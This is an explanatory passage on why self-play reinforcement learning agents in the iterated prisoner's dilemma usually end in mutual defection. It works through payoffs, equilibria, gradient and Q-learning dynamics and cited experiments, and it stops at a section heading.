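# Why reinforcement learning agents trained by self-play fail to cooperate reliably, and why their strategies are hard to explain

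## What happens when a learning agent plays a repeated dilemma against itself?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. If the task is a game, the agent needs another player, and the easiest one to supply is a copy of itself or another agent that learns by the same method. This arrangement, called self-play, has produced programs that play backgammon, Go and chess at or above champion level. In those games one side's gain is the other side's loss, but in many situations outside games both sides can do well or both can do badly. When two countries decide how much carbon to emit, for example, each has its own incentive to emit more, even though both end up worse off if both do so.

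Researchers study such situations in a stripped-down form, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or to defect. Self-play gives no reliable result there. Two agents may settle into cooperation, or one may come to live off the other, but standard agents typically end in unconditional defection, as Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, report, and that pays both of them less than cooperation would. (Less for the players, that is. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, treat the same game as a model of pricing programs that learn to keep prices high, where cooperation between the players is bad news for their customers.)

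### The game and its equilibria

In each round both players choose at the same time. Take these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the co-player (the other agent in the game) does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the co-player defects. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of strategies at which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

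Repetition changes the incentives, because a defection in one round can reduce rewards in later rounds. A reward that arrives t rounds from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. One can also read γ as the probability that there will be another round, so at γ = 0.9 the game lasts ten rounds on average. Suppose the co-player plays grim trigger, which cooperates only as long as both players have always cooperated. Always cooperating with it is worth 3/(1 − γ). Always defecting earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 1/3 or more, and at γ = 0.9 it is worth 30, compared with 13 for defection.

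Two grim-trigger players form an equilibrium in which both always cooperate. Two players who always defect form another, with a discounted return of 10 each at γ = 0.9, since neither gains by cooperating alone. The cooperative equilibrium requires that the game have no known last round. If it had one, both players would defect in that round whatever happened earlier. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

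*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) summarises the folk theorems, a family of general results from game theory. If γ is close enough to 1, a pair of returns can be achieved in some equilibrium as long as the players can jointly produce it and each receives at least the lowest return the other could force on it. In this game that minimum is 1 per round, so some equilibria are unequal. For example, one player can defect every second round while the other always cooperates, for averages of 3.5 and 1.5, provided that any departure from the pattern triggers permanent defection.

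### How the agents learn

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards an agent receives by following it. In a game, the return also depends on the co-player's policy.

Policy-gradient learning adjusts the policy directly. The agent plays, and the update makes actions that preceded high returns more probable and the others less so. On average this moves the policy's parameters a small step in the direction in which the expected return rises fastest. Q-learning goes by way of estimates. For each situation s and action a the agent stores a number Q(s, a), an estimate of the return from taking a in s and the highest-rated action ever after. After each round that number moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward r just received plus the discounted best estimate in the new situation s′:

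Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose both players defected last round, and the agent's estimate for cooperating in that situation is 20. This round, both cooperate. If the best estimate after mutual cooperation is 25 and γ is 0.9, the target is 3 + 0.9 × 25 = 25.5, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 20.55. The agent usually plays its highest-rated action, but with a small probability ε it plays the other one, so that it keeps gathering evidence about both.

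Both rules come from settings with one agent and an environment that doesn't change. A naive learner applies them unmodified, improving its own return while treating the co-player's policy as fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this assumption is correct against a frozen opponent but wrong during a training run in which every agent is changing at once.

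### One policy in both seats, or two learners

Albrecht and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-play. In "algorithm self-play", each agent has its own policy, but all of them use the same learning method. In "policy self-play", a single policy plays both sides. The single policy can learn faster because it trains on experience from both sides, but the roles in the game have to be symmetrical. The prisoner's dilemma is symmetrical, so experimenters can use either kind, and details of that choice can reverse the result.

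Suppose that in a single round the agent cooperates with probability p and the co-player with probability q. From the table, the agent's expected payoff is 1 − p + 3q. If the update holds q fixed, the payoff falls as p rises, so learning moves towards defection. But if both players use the same policy and the update includes the effect of changing it for both, then q = p. The payoff becomes 1 + 2p, and learning moves towards cooperation.

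Aghajohari and colleagues prove more generally that, in a symmetric game, taking a gradient through both copies of the policy is equivalent to training with shared rewards. In a zero-sum game, that gradient is zero. By symmetry, a change in the copy's policy affects the learner's return just as the same change in the learner's policy affects the copy's return, so the update follows the gradient of the sum of both returns. They add this gradient as an extra training term to push agents to cooperate with themselves. Cooperation reached this way is weak evidence about self-interested learners, because the training objective included the co-player's reward.

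Sharing a policy does not by itself pool the rewards. Bertrand and colleagues let both players act from one table of Q-values, but each update treats the copy's move as part of the environment. In policy-gradient code, whether the rewards are pooled can depend on which return multiplies the copy's actions. The learner remains naive if it is the copy's own return, but if it is the learner's return, the two are in effect working for a common score.

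### Four strategies that remember one round

A policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, and after ten rounds there are already more than a million possible histories. Much of the theory therefore restricts itself to memory-one strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the previous round. Five numbers specify such a strategy: the probability of cooperating in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes. The restriction costs less than one might expect. Press and Dyson proved in 2012, as *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) recounts, that a player with a longer memory gets no advantage from it against a memory-one player, because some memory-one strategy would have led to the same score. (The proof does not stretch to a co-player that is still learning, whose behaviour depends on much more than the last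 round.)

Four memory-one strategies come up again and again. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| Strategy | Opening move | After both cooperated | After it cooperated and the co-player defected | After it defected and the co-player cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
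| Pavlov | C | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat repeats the co-player's last action. Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its own last action after a payoff of 3 or 4 and changes it after 0 or 1, which amounts to cooperating whenever both players made the same choice in the last round. Pavlov's punishment is weaker because it lasts only one round. A player who defects once against it gets 4 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, instead of the 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. Two Pavlov players are therefore in equilibrium only if γ is at least 1/2, while 1/3 is enough for grim trigger and tit-for-tat.

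### Why the zero-sum guarantee disappears

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a learning algorithm for such games, explains that the equilibria are also interchangeable. If each player takes their strategy from a different equilibrium, the two strategies still form an equilibrium. An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy can therefore expect at least the value of the game against any opponent. It does not matter which equilibrium self-play found, or that the agent trained only against a copy of itself.

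Finding a Nash equilibrium can still be hard. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that only learns the best reply to its own last policy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if such a sequence of policies converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, but that it may not converge. Once the agent finds an equilibrium in a game like this, though, it doesn't need to choose between that equilibrium and others.

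The repeated dilemma has more than one equilibrium. At γ = 0.9, one gives each player 30 and another gives each player 10. Strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together. If an agent that always defects plays a grim-trigger agent, they get 13 and 9, and each would do better with a different strategy. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) uses a simple coordination game to make the same point, that outside two-player constant-sum games, a strategy learned in self-play has no general guarantee against new opponents. Always defecting comes closest to the guarantee available in a zero-sum game. It secures 1 per round against any opponent, and no policy that risks cooperating with an unknown co-player secures as much. Such caution is sound in chess, but in the repeated dilemma it leads both agents to the equilibrium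 that gives them only 10.

The equilibrium the learners reach then depends on the learning rule and on where they start. Suppose each agent chooses only between always defect and grim trigger, again at γ = 0.9, and let q be the probability that the co-player chooses grim trigger. Grim trigger has an expected return of 9 + 21q and always defect has 10 + 3q, so grim trigger is better when q exceeds 1/18. Two naive learners move towards cooperation if both start with a probability of grim trigger above 1/18, and towards defection if both start below it. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is called its basin of attraction. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) describes how self-play may also reach different equilibria from different initial strategies in symmetric games with more than two players.

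This example overstates the size of cooperation's basin of attraction because it supplies the agents with a finished retaliatory strategy. A real learner has to build one from separate action probabilities, usually starting from roughly random play. Against a co-player whose moves do not depend on the past, defection scores one point more than cooperation in every round.

### Four meanings of "stable"

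An outcome of learning can be stable in four senses, and they come apart.

Learning may stop at a fixed point, which is a policy or pair of policies that the learning rule leaves unchanged. A fixed point need not be good. Two policy-gradient agents that cooperate with probability 1 never try defecting, so neither discovers that defecting would earn it a higher reward.

After a disturbance, learning may or may not return to a point where it had stopped. At q = 1/18, the learners in the example above have no reason to move in either direction, but any small disturbance moves them towards cooperation or defection, and they don't return.

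Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by deviating alone, but they need not be a fixed point of learning. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, worked out where two players end up if they take turns learning their best memory-one strategy. Among deterministic strategies that both players share, they found always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov, but not tit-for-tat, although two tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium at γ = 0.9. If the co-player defects once, tit-for-tat retaliates, and against another tit-for-tat player this leads to payoffs that alternate between 4 and 0, with a discounted total of about 21. Letting the defection pass would restore mutual cooperation, worth 30. An agent that learns the value of each action in each situation will therefore learn to let it pass, and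 is then no longer playing tit-for-tat. The Nash condition does not cover this case because two tit-for-tat players never reach it. An equilibrium is called subgame perfect if it holds after every possible history, and always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov all meet this stricter standard when γ is high enough.

Finally, the behaviour may persist with a new partner. Researchers check this by cross-play, which pairs agents with partners from separate training runs or other methods. Pavlov is a fixed point and an equilibrium with itself, but against an agent that always defects, it cooperates every second round. It then averages 0.5 per round, half of what it would get by always defecting, while the defector averages 2.5.

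### What an explanation has to deliver

Explaining a policy means being able to predict its replies, including those to events that have not happened yet. A description can fit the record of play without making such predictions possible. Two tit-for-tat players, two grim-trigger players, two Pavlov players and two unconditional cooperators all leave the same record of unbroken cooperation. They differ only in their off-path responses, meaning what each policy would do in situations that its normal play never reaches. Knowing that two policies are in equilibrium is not enough to predict these responses either, because, as Albrecht and colleagues note, an equilibrium does not specify behaviour off its own path.

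The five probabilities of a memory-one policy explain it completely, because anyone who has them can work out how it will play against any co-player whose strategy is known. A neural network that responds to a long history has no such short table. A rule that explained the network would have to be far shorter than the list of possible histories and still predict the network's reply to histories nobody has tried. Researchers can test a proposed rule by producing one of those histories, for instance by making the co-player defect after a hundred rounds of cooperation, and checking whether the network replies as predicted.

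## Why does gradient learning usually end in mutual defection?

We can calculate exactly what two memory-one policies earn against each other and which way a learning rule will move them. From most of the likely starting points, the rule moves them towards defection.

### The exact return and the naive step

The calculation follows Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. After any round the game is in one of four states, CC, CD, DC or DD, with the learner's own move first. Suppose that in some state the learner cooperates with probability x and the co-player with probability y. The next round then ends in the four states with these probabilities:

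CC: xy  CD: x(1 − y)  DC: (1 − x)y  DD: (1 − x)(1 − y)

One such row for each current state makes a 4 × 4 transition matrix M. The two opening probabilities make one more row of the same kind, u, for the first round. With the payoffs in the same order, r = (3, 0, 4, 1), the learner expects ur in the first round, uMr in the second, uM²r in the third and so on. The discounted sum is

V = u (I + γM + γ²M² + …) r = u (I − γM)⁻¹ r

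where I is the identity matrix. If both agents flip a fair coin in every state, every entry of M is 1/4 and each agent expects 2 points a round. V is then 2/(1 − γ), or 20 at γ = 0.9.

V depends on ten probabilities, five from each agent. A naive learner changes only its own five and holds the other five fixed:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇θ₁ V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies, δ is the step size, and the gradient ∇θ₁ V₁ lists how fast the learner's return rises with each of its own probabilities. The co-player makes the same kind of step at the same moment, using its own return. (Real programs usually adjust unbounded parameters, convert them to probabilities, and estimate the gradient from sampled games. This changes the size of the steps, but on average it doesn't change which probabilities go up and which go down.)

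### The first updates

Suppose learning starts from the two coin-flippers. Against a co-player that cooperates half the time whatever happens, defecting earns (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 a round and cooperating earns (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Each extra act of cooperation loses the learner one point and gains it nothing later, so all five slopes are negative. At γ = 0.9, the slope is −1 for the opening move and −2.25 for each of the four states, because the discounted number of visits to each state is 2.25. With a step size of 0.01, one update lowers both agents' four state probabilities from 0.5 to 0.4775. At the next update, each agent faces a co-player that cooperates slightly less often and whose moves still don't depend on what the learner did, so defecting still earns one point more.

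In *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) saw this early drift toward defection in all the learners they trained on the dilemma. They attributed it to random play, in which the gains from exploiting the other agent outweigh the losses from mutual defection. In their purely selfish learners, the drift continued until both agents defected.

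The five probabilities fall at different rates, though, because a state's slope is proportional to how often play visits that state. Once both agents cooperate in about 30% of rounds, about 9% of rounds end in mutual cooperation and 49% in mutual defection, so the probability of cooperating after mutual defection falls roughly five times as fast as the probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation. Learning therefore leaves some conditional cooperation as a side effect, and whether there is enough of it to matter depends on a threshold.

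### How much reciprocity cooperation needs

Suppose the co-player's policy is reactive, meaning that it responds only to the learner's last move. The co-player cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperates and with probability q after the learner defects. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, and always defect has p = q = 0. We call q the co-player's forgiveness and p − q its reciprocity.

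With the payoffs used here, a learner's reward in any round is 1, minus 1 if it cooperates, plus 3 if the co-player does. Cooperating now costs 1. It also raises the chance that the co-player cooperates next round by p − q, which is worth 3γ(p − q) when discounted to the present. Adding this up over the whole game gives

V = K + [3γ(p − q) − 1] X

where X is the expected discounted number of rounds in which the learner cooperates, and K collects everything the learner can't influence. Cooperating more is therefore worthwhile exactly when

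γ(p − q) > 1/3

Tit-for-tat satisfies this condition whenever γ is above 1/3. A co-player that always cooperates or always defects never satisfies it, because its reciprocity is zero.

Suppose p and q are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1. A random policy then has a 2/9 chance of meeting the condition, because the share of policies with p − q above 1/3 is half of (2/3)². Both agents begin by learning to cooperate only if both policies meet the condition, which has a probability of 4/81, or about 5%. At γ = 0.9, the required reciprocity is 0.37, and the two probabilities drop to about 20% and 4%. These figures apply only to the first update. Both agents' reciprocity changes as they learn, so a pair can cross the threshold later in either direction.

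### Why rising cooperation can undercut itself

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) shows that for reactive policies, the slopes of a learner's payoff in its own p and q have the same sign. That sign depends only on whether the co-player's reciprocity is above or below a threshold. With the payoffs here and the paper's undiscounted long-run average, the threshold is exactly 1/3. So p and q rise or fall together, but p − q, which gave the other agent a reason to cooperate, doesn't necessarily rise with them.

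If the two learners are identical, as when one policy plays both seats and each update treats the copy as fixed, the slopes in p and q are in the ratio q to 1 − p, so with small steps q² + (1 − p)² stays constant. The policy moves along an arc of a circle centred on tit-for-tat and stops if it reaches the threshold or the edge of the square of possible policies. The table shows how learning proceeds from four starting points.

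| Start (p, q) | Reciprocity at start | First move | End (p, q) | Cooperation rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 | both rise | 1, 0.14 | 50% to 100% |
| 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4 | both rise | 0.53, 0.20 | 17% to 29% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2 | both fall | 0.45, 0.11 | 50% to 17% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | both fall | 0.29, 0 | 50% to 0% |

A pair that starts near tit-for-tat has more than enough reciprocity and ends in full cooperation. The pair at (0.5, 0.1) also starts above the threshold, but its forgiveness at first rises five times as fast as its p. Its reciprocity shrinks from 0.4 to 1/3, where the incentive to cooperate any further disappears. In the third row, forgiveness falls so much faster than p that reciprocity climbs back to 1/3 and the decline in cooperation stops. For the coin-flippers in the last row, reciprocity peaks at 0.29, just below the 1/3 needed to stop the decline.

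The second and third rows make the learning rule look better than it is, because their resting points depend on the two agents being exactly alike. Suppose one agent's reciprocity is slightly above 1/3 and the other's is slightly below. The first agent gets a lower return from cooperating with the second than from defecting, so its p and q both fall. Its q falls faster, which raises its reciprocity. The second agent's p and q both rise, and its q rises faster, which lowers its reciprocity. The difference between the agents grows, and the pair leaves the resting point.

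### What the naive gradient leaves out

In the formula for V above, the learner's own reciprocity matters only through its effect on how often the learner cooperates. With a reactive co-player, a naive update can raise or lower the learner's cooperation, but it does not reward making that cooperation conditional, so reciprocity changes only as a side effect.

But a learner's reciprocity affects whether its partner learns to cooperate. Suppose agent A's reciprocity is 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Each time agent B cooperates, it gives up one point and gets back 3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35, so B's updates make it more cooperative, and A gains three points each additional time B cooperates. If A's reciprocity falls to 0.3, B gets back only 0.81 and learns to defect. This alone is reason enough for A to keep its reciprocity high.

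A's gradient leaves this out because it treats B's policy as fixed. After B's next step, A's return will be V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B), and Δθ_B also depends on θ_A because B computed it while playing against A. The naive gradient differentiates V_A only with respect to its first argument, θ_A, and omits the effect θ_A has through Δθ_B. Foerster and colleagues add a correction term for this effect.

### What happened when researchers ran it

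Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners 50 times, using the exact return formula and γ = 0.96. Each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for defecting on a cooperator and −3 for cooperating with a defector. By the end, the agents had learned to defect in every state, and their average reward per round was −1.98, close to the −2 of mutual defection. The standard deviation was 0.14, and 49 runs ending in mutual defection and one in cooperation would give this mean and spread. The same derivation as above gives a threshold of 1/2 for this game, so only about 1% of uniformly random reactive pairs would start by moving towards cooperation. Learners that estimated the gradient from sampled games also averaged −1.98.

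Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tried to make things easier for cooperation. In an experiment in their appendix, two agents with memory-one policies learned by policy gradient, and each game began as though both had just cooperated. It then had a 5% chance of ending after every round, so that games lasted about 20 rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection 0. The experimenters varied the temptation w, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, and set the cooperator's loss in that case at 1.5w. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov were all available to the agents, and people in laboratory experiments find cooperative strategies at comparable settings. Cooperation was nevertheless robust only when w was so low that the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma, a case in which they describe cooperation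 as the dominant choice. (Taken literally, their formula for the loss would still make defection the better reply to a defector at the temptation of 0.5 that they mention, so the exact payoffs in this case are uncertain.)

The setting was less favourable to cooperation than it sounds. With w at 1.1, exploiting a cooperator earns only 0.1 more than cooperating with it, but the exploited cooperator loses 1.65. Against a coin-flipping co-player, defecting therefore earns 0.55 a round and cooperating earns −0.33, so the first updates would have pushed hard towards defection even though the temptation to exploit a cooperator was tiny. The experiment does establish that having retaliatory strategies available and starting from a friendly opening aren't enough to produce cooperation.

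These are old experiments with small policies, but the basic result has held up. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports that ordinary policy gradient still cooperates at close to the lowest possible level in the iterated dilemma. It also tests a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, so no player needs to threaten retaliation. Even there, ordinary policy gradient reached mutual cooperation from only 27.0% of the starting points on an evenly spaced grid.

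### A population can succeed where a pair fails

Biologists have long known that retaliators, such as tit-for-tat players, can take over a population of defectors. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain why this doesn't help two learners. In a population, a rare tit-for-tat player loses one round to each defector it meets, but gains many rounds of cooperation whenever it meets another tit-for-tat player. In a pair, a learner that switches to tit-for-tat has only a defector to play against.

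Wolfe and Plotkin simulated such a population with 2,500 gradient learners that started with random reactive policies. At each step, every agent played all the others and computed the gradient of its average payoff against the whole population. All agents then updated their policies simultaneously, each following its own gradient. This is the naive gradient averaged over many co-players, with no foresight and no term for anyone else's reward. Receiving cooperation added 1 to an agent's payoff and giving it subtracted 1/2, so the threshold was 1/2. In one version, all agents had a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, each agent kept its own rate, drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.39.

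The population ended in unconditional defection when rates were equal. When rates varied, it moved to generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that nearly always cooperates after the other player cooperates and does so about half the time after the other player defects. Payoffs then came close to the highest possible.

At the start, both slopes are negative for every agent, as for the coin-flippers. The fast learners quickly stop forgiving, and soon most of the population defects. An agent surrounded by defectors rarely responds to cooperation, so its p hardly changes. In a population of only defectors, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as p. The slow learners, which have barely changed by this point, now lose their forgiveness too but keep a high p, so they become close to tit-for-tat players. Once there are enough of them, they give one another a reason to cooperate more, and the defectors later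 follow.

The population with equal learning rates reaches the unforgiving stage with a higher average p, but the one with varied rates has a higher maximum. To check that the distribution of p determined the outcome, Wolfe and Plotkin swapped the learning rates at that stage. The population that began with varied rates still ended up cooperating after they gave all its agents the same low rate, and the one that began with equal rates still ended in defection after they gave it varied rates.

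The cooperative end state is fragile because reciprocity at generous tit-for-tat is exactly at the threshold. If all agents become slightly more forgiving, reciprocity falls below it, and every agent's updates then lower its cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed random fractions of the population in random directions, in 500 simulations for each version. Populations with varied learning rates always returned to the line of policies that reliably reward cooperation, but no agent returned in any population with equal rates. They also prove that populations with equal rates cannot recover, but only when identical agents all shift together to a policy below the threshold and the learning rate is small enough. For mixed disturbances, the only evidence is from the simulations.

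This doesn't overturn the earlier results for two agents. Wolfe and Plotkin found that small random disturbances to the updates could also bring a population with equal rates to cooperation, but an isolated pair with the same kind of noise still ended in mutual defection. Populations of ten gave mixed outcomes. Their agents also had exact gradients and could use only reactive policies, which rules out grim trigger, Pavlov and most extortionate strategies. The result does refute the broader claim that selfish gradient learners must end up defecting. Ordinary self-play, with one copy or one partner, lacks the variety of co-players that led to cooperation here.

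### Does the failure carry over to grid worlds?

Cooperating is a single action in a matrix game but a long series of moves in most situations, so researchers have built small video-game-like worlds to test whether the result still holds there. The most common is the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent walk around a grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent earns one point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two. If both agents pick up every coin they can, each averages zero points.

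Foerster and colleagues found that naive learners collected coins without regard to colour over ten training runs. Badjatiya and colleagues got the same result on a 3 × 3 grid over 20 runs, where a selfish learner was as likely to take the other's coin as its own. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs on a 5 × 5 version of the coin game. In test games between agents trained selfishly, each averaged 2 points, compared with 68 for agents trained on the sum of both rewards. They also altered the Atari game Pong so that scoring earned one point and took two from the other player. The best joint strategy is therefore never to score, and agents trained on the joint reward gently hit the ball back and forth. Selfish training led to suboptimal play in all 18 runs, with agents competing to score.

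These experiments are not equally good evidence about why gradient learning ends in defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents saw only the current state of the game and had no memory of what the other agent had done, so they could not retaliate. Mutual defection was therefore the only stable outcome open to them, and the learning rule doesn't fully explain it. Foerster and colleagues' agents had recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and could in principle have learned to answer a stolen coin with a theft. They also failed to cooperate, and their failure is better evidence about the learning rule.

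Defection in grid worlds also depends on how scarce resources are. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by Leibo and colleagues, in which independent learners in a fruit-gathering game cooperated more when resources were plentiful and less when they were scarce. Those agents used deep Q-learning, which estimates action values with a neural network, so the result doesn't bear directly on policy gradients. But it suggests that scarcity affects how much a selfish learner gains by getting in the other's way, much as the payoffs do in the matrix game. Wang and colleagues controlled cooperation by adding a weighted share of the other agent's reward to each agent's own, and a weight of zero produced the more selfish policies.

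Naive learners also usually failed to cooperate in these grid-world studies, which all date from 2017 to 2020 and used small networks. The studies provide much less evidence about whether the cause is the same shortage of reciprocity, because none of them measured how an agent's behaviour changed after the other agent had helped or harmed it.

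## When do agents that learn action values cooperate, and does it last?

A naive gradient learner changes its probability of cooperating gradually, and from most starting points mainly downwards. A Q-learner's behaviour changes in jumps, because it estimates the value of each action and plays the one with the higher estimate. The estimates can drift for many rounds without affecting what it does, until one overtakes the other and steady defection turns into cooperation in a single round. Pairs of Q-learners sometimes reach cooperation this way, depending on the payoffs, their initial estimates and how much they explore, but even a very long stretch of cooperation can end.

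### Policies that survive their own updates

An agent that remembers one round distinguishes four situations, CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is its own move. It keeps eight estimates, one for each action in each situation. For example, Q(DD, C) is its estimate for cooperating after mutual defection.

There are sixteen deterministic policies, one for each way of assigning C or D to the four situations. Usui and Ueda found in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* that three of these are fixed points. Always defect is one at every γ, grim trigger only when γ is above 1/3, and Pavlov only when γ is above 1/2.

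Pavlov's threshold is the ratio of what a single defection gains now to what it loses one round later:

γ > (4 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1/2

After mutual defection the comparison is the same, because Pavlov cooperates there too. The result depends heavily on the payoffs. Many studies use 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting then gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so Pavlov would be a fixed point only if γ exceeded 1, which no discount factor does. Grim trigger is then the only cooperative fixed point left, and it needs γ above 1/2.

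Tit-for-tat fails when γ is above 1/3 because the learner comes to forgive a defection. Forgiving is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is then more than the 4/(1 − γ²) from retaliating. If γ is below 1/3, the learner defects even after mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat therefore survives only when γ is exactly 1/3, where the two values are equal.

### From defection to Pavlov in three phases

Bertrand and colleagues proved that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself can start out always defecting and end up playing Pavlov. Both players use the same Q-table, and in the simplest version of the proof they never explore. In the following example, γ = 0.9, α = 0.1, and defecting starts with the higher estimated value in all four situations.

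| | Q(DD, C) | Q(DD, D) | Q(CC, C) | Q(CC, D) | What both players do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 | 18 | 25 | 27 | Defect every round |
| After 47 rounds | 15 | 14.99 | 25 | 27 | Alternate between cooperating and defecting |
| After 51 rounds | 17.23 | 14.99 | 25 | 24.93 | Cooperate every round |
| Eventually | 18.06 | 14.99 | 30 | 24.93 | Cooperate every round |

At first both players defect and earn 1 a round. Only the estimate for defecting after mutual defection changes, falling towards 10, the value of defecting forever. After 47 rounds it drops below 15, where the estimate for cooperating still stands because the agent has never tried it.

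The policy is now to cooperate after mutual defection and defect otherwise, which Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift. Two copies of it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each time they defect after mutual cooperation, they earn only 1, and the estimated value of defecting in that situation falls. The estimate is moving toward 19.47 but only has to drop below 25, which takes four rounds in this example.

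From then on the agent also cooperates after mutual cooperation, which makes its policy Pavlov. The estimated value of cooperating rises towards 30, and without exploration the policy doesn't change again.

The starting estimates have to be optimistic, within limits. At γ = 0.9, the true value of cooperating alone against a permanent defector is 9, but the agent never leaves always defect unless its estimate for cooperating after mutual defection starts above 10. The theorem also requires that estimate to start below 19.47. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation has to start between 19.47 and 30. If it starts lower, the players can alternate forever, and if it starts higher, the agent may go back to defecting once the estimate falls to its true value. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection also has to start below the one for cooperating after mutual cooperation.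 In Bertrand and colleagues' simulations, runs that broke one of the conditions did not reach Pavlov.

The conditions are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary. Bertrand and colleagues suggest training under random play first as a practical way to get an optimistic start. With the payoffs used here, this gives estimates of 25 for defecting and 24 for cooperating in every situation, which breaks two of the conditions. Yet if the agents then play without exploring, at α = 0.1, they reach Pavlov after 21 rounds.

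However, the agents learn only half of the final policy. Two copies that act from one table and never explore always make the same move, so CD and DC never occur. Pavlov retaliates by defecting in those situations, but here that behavior is left over from the initial table.

### Step size and exploration

Bertrand and colleagues show that agents that explore reach "Pavlov or lose-shift" with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, if the step size α and the exploration rate ε are small enough. This takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. A small step size helps because a few accidental moves can't shift the estimates far enough to disrupt the sequence of phases. Lose-shift counts as cooperative in the theorem, but two lose-shift players cooperate only every second round and average 2 points.

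Experiments confirm this pattern. Bertrand and colleagues ran the algorithm 100 times for each combination of α and ε, with 2,000 rounds per run and optimistic starting estimates. Smaller values of α and ε made cooperation more likely, and no run cooperated at ε = 0.2. Cooperation was relatively easy in this game because defecting on a cooperator gained only an eighth of the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Pavlov therefore required γ above 1/8, and they set γ at 0.6.

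Exploration also weakens the incentive to cooperate. Suppose both players follow Pavlov but play the other action with probability ε. After matching moves, when both should cooperate, an agent that follows the policy expects 3 − 3ε this round. After different moves, when both should defect, it expects 1 + 3ε. What follows is the same in either case, so a match is worth 2 − 6ε more than a mismatch. Cooperating after a match costs 1 point and makes another match more likely by 1 − 2ε. Pavlov is therefore a fixed point only if

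γ (1 − 2ε)(2 − 6ε) > 1

At γ = 0.9 this allows an exploration rate of up to about 10%. Even as γ approaches 1, the limit is below 12%.

Bertrand and colleagues attribute the failure at ε = 0.2 to Pavlov no longer being stable there. But with the payoffs from their experiment, the formula in their appendix gives a stability limit of about ε = 0.26. Pavlov was therefore still a fixed point at 0.2, and the agents failed to reach it or stay there. A more likely cause is that frequent accidental moves disrupted the three phases.

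A deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, also learned to play Pavlov. Bertrand and colleagues first trained a small network for 500 iterations against a random player, then let it play itself while ε fell from 1/2 to 0.01. Its strategy changed in a different sequence from the one in the proof. The network first learned to cooperate after one-sided defections, then after mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and it began to punish one-sided defection only around iteration 6,000. Reaching Pavlov therefore doesn't seem to depend on the exact sequence in the proof, at least in this easy game and with one network playing both sides.

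### Two agents with separate tables

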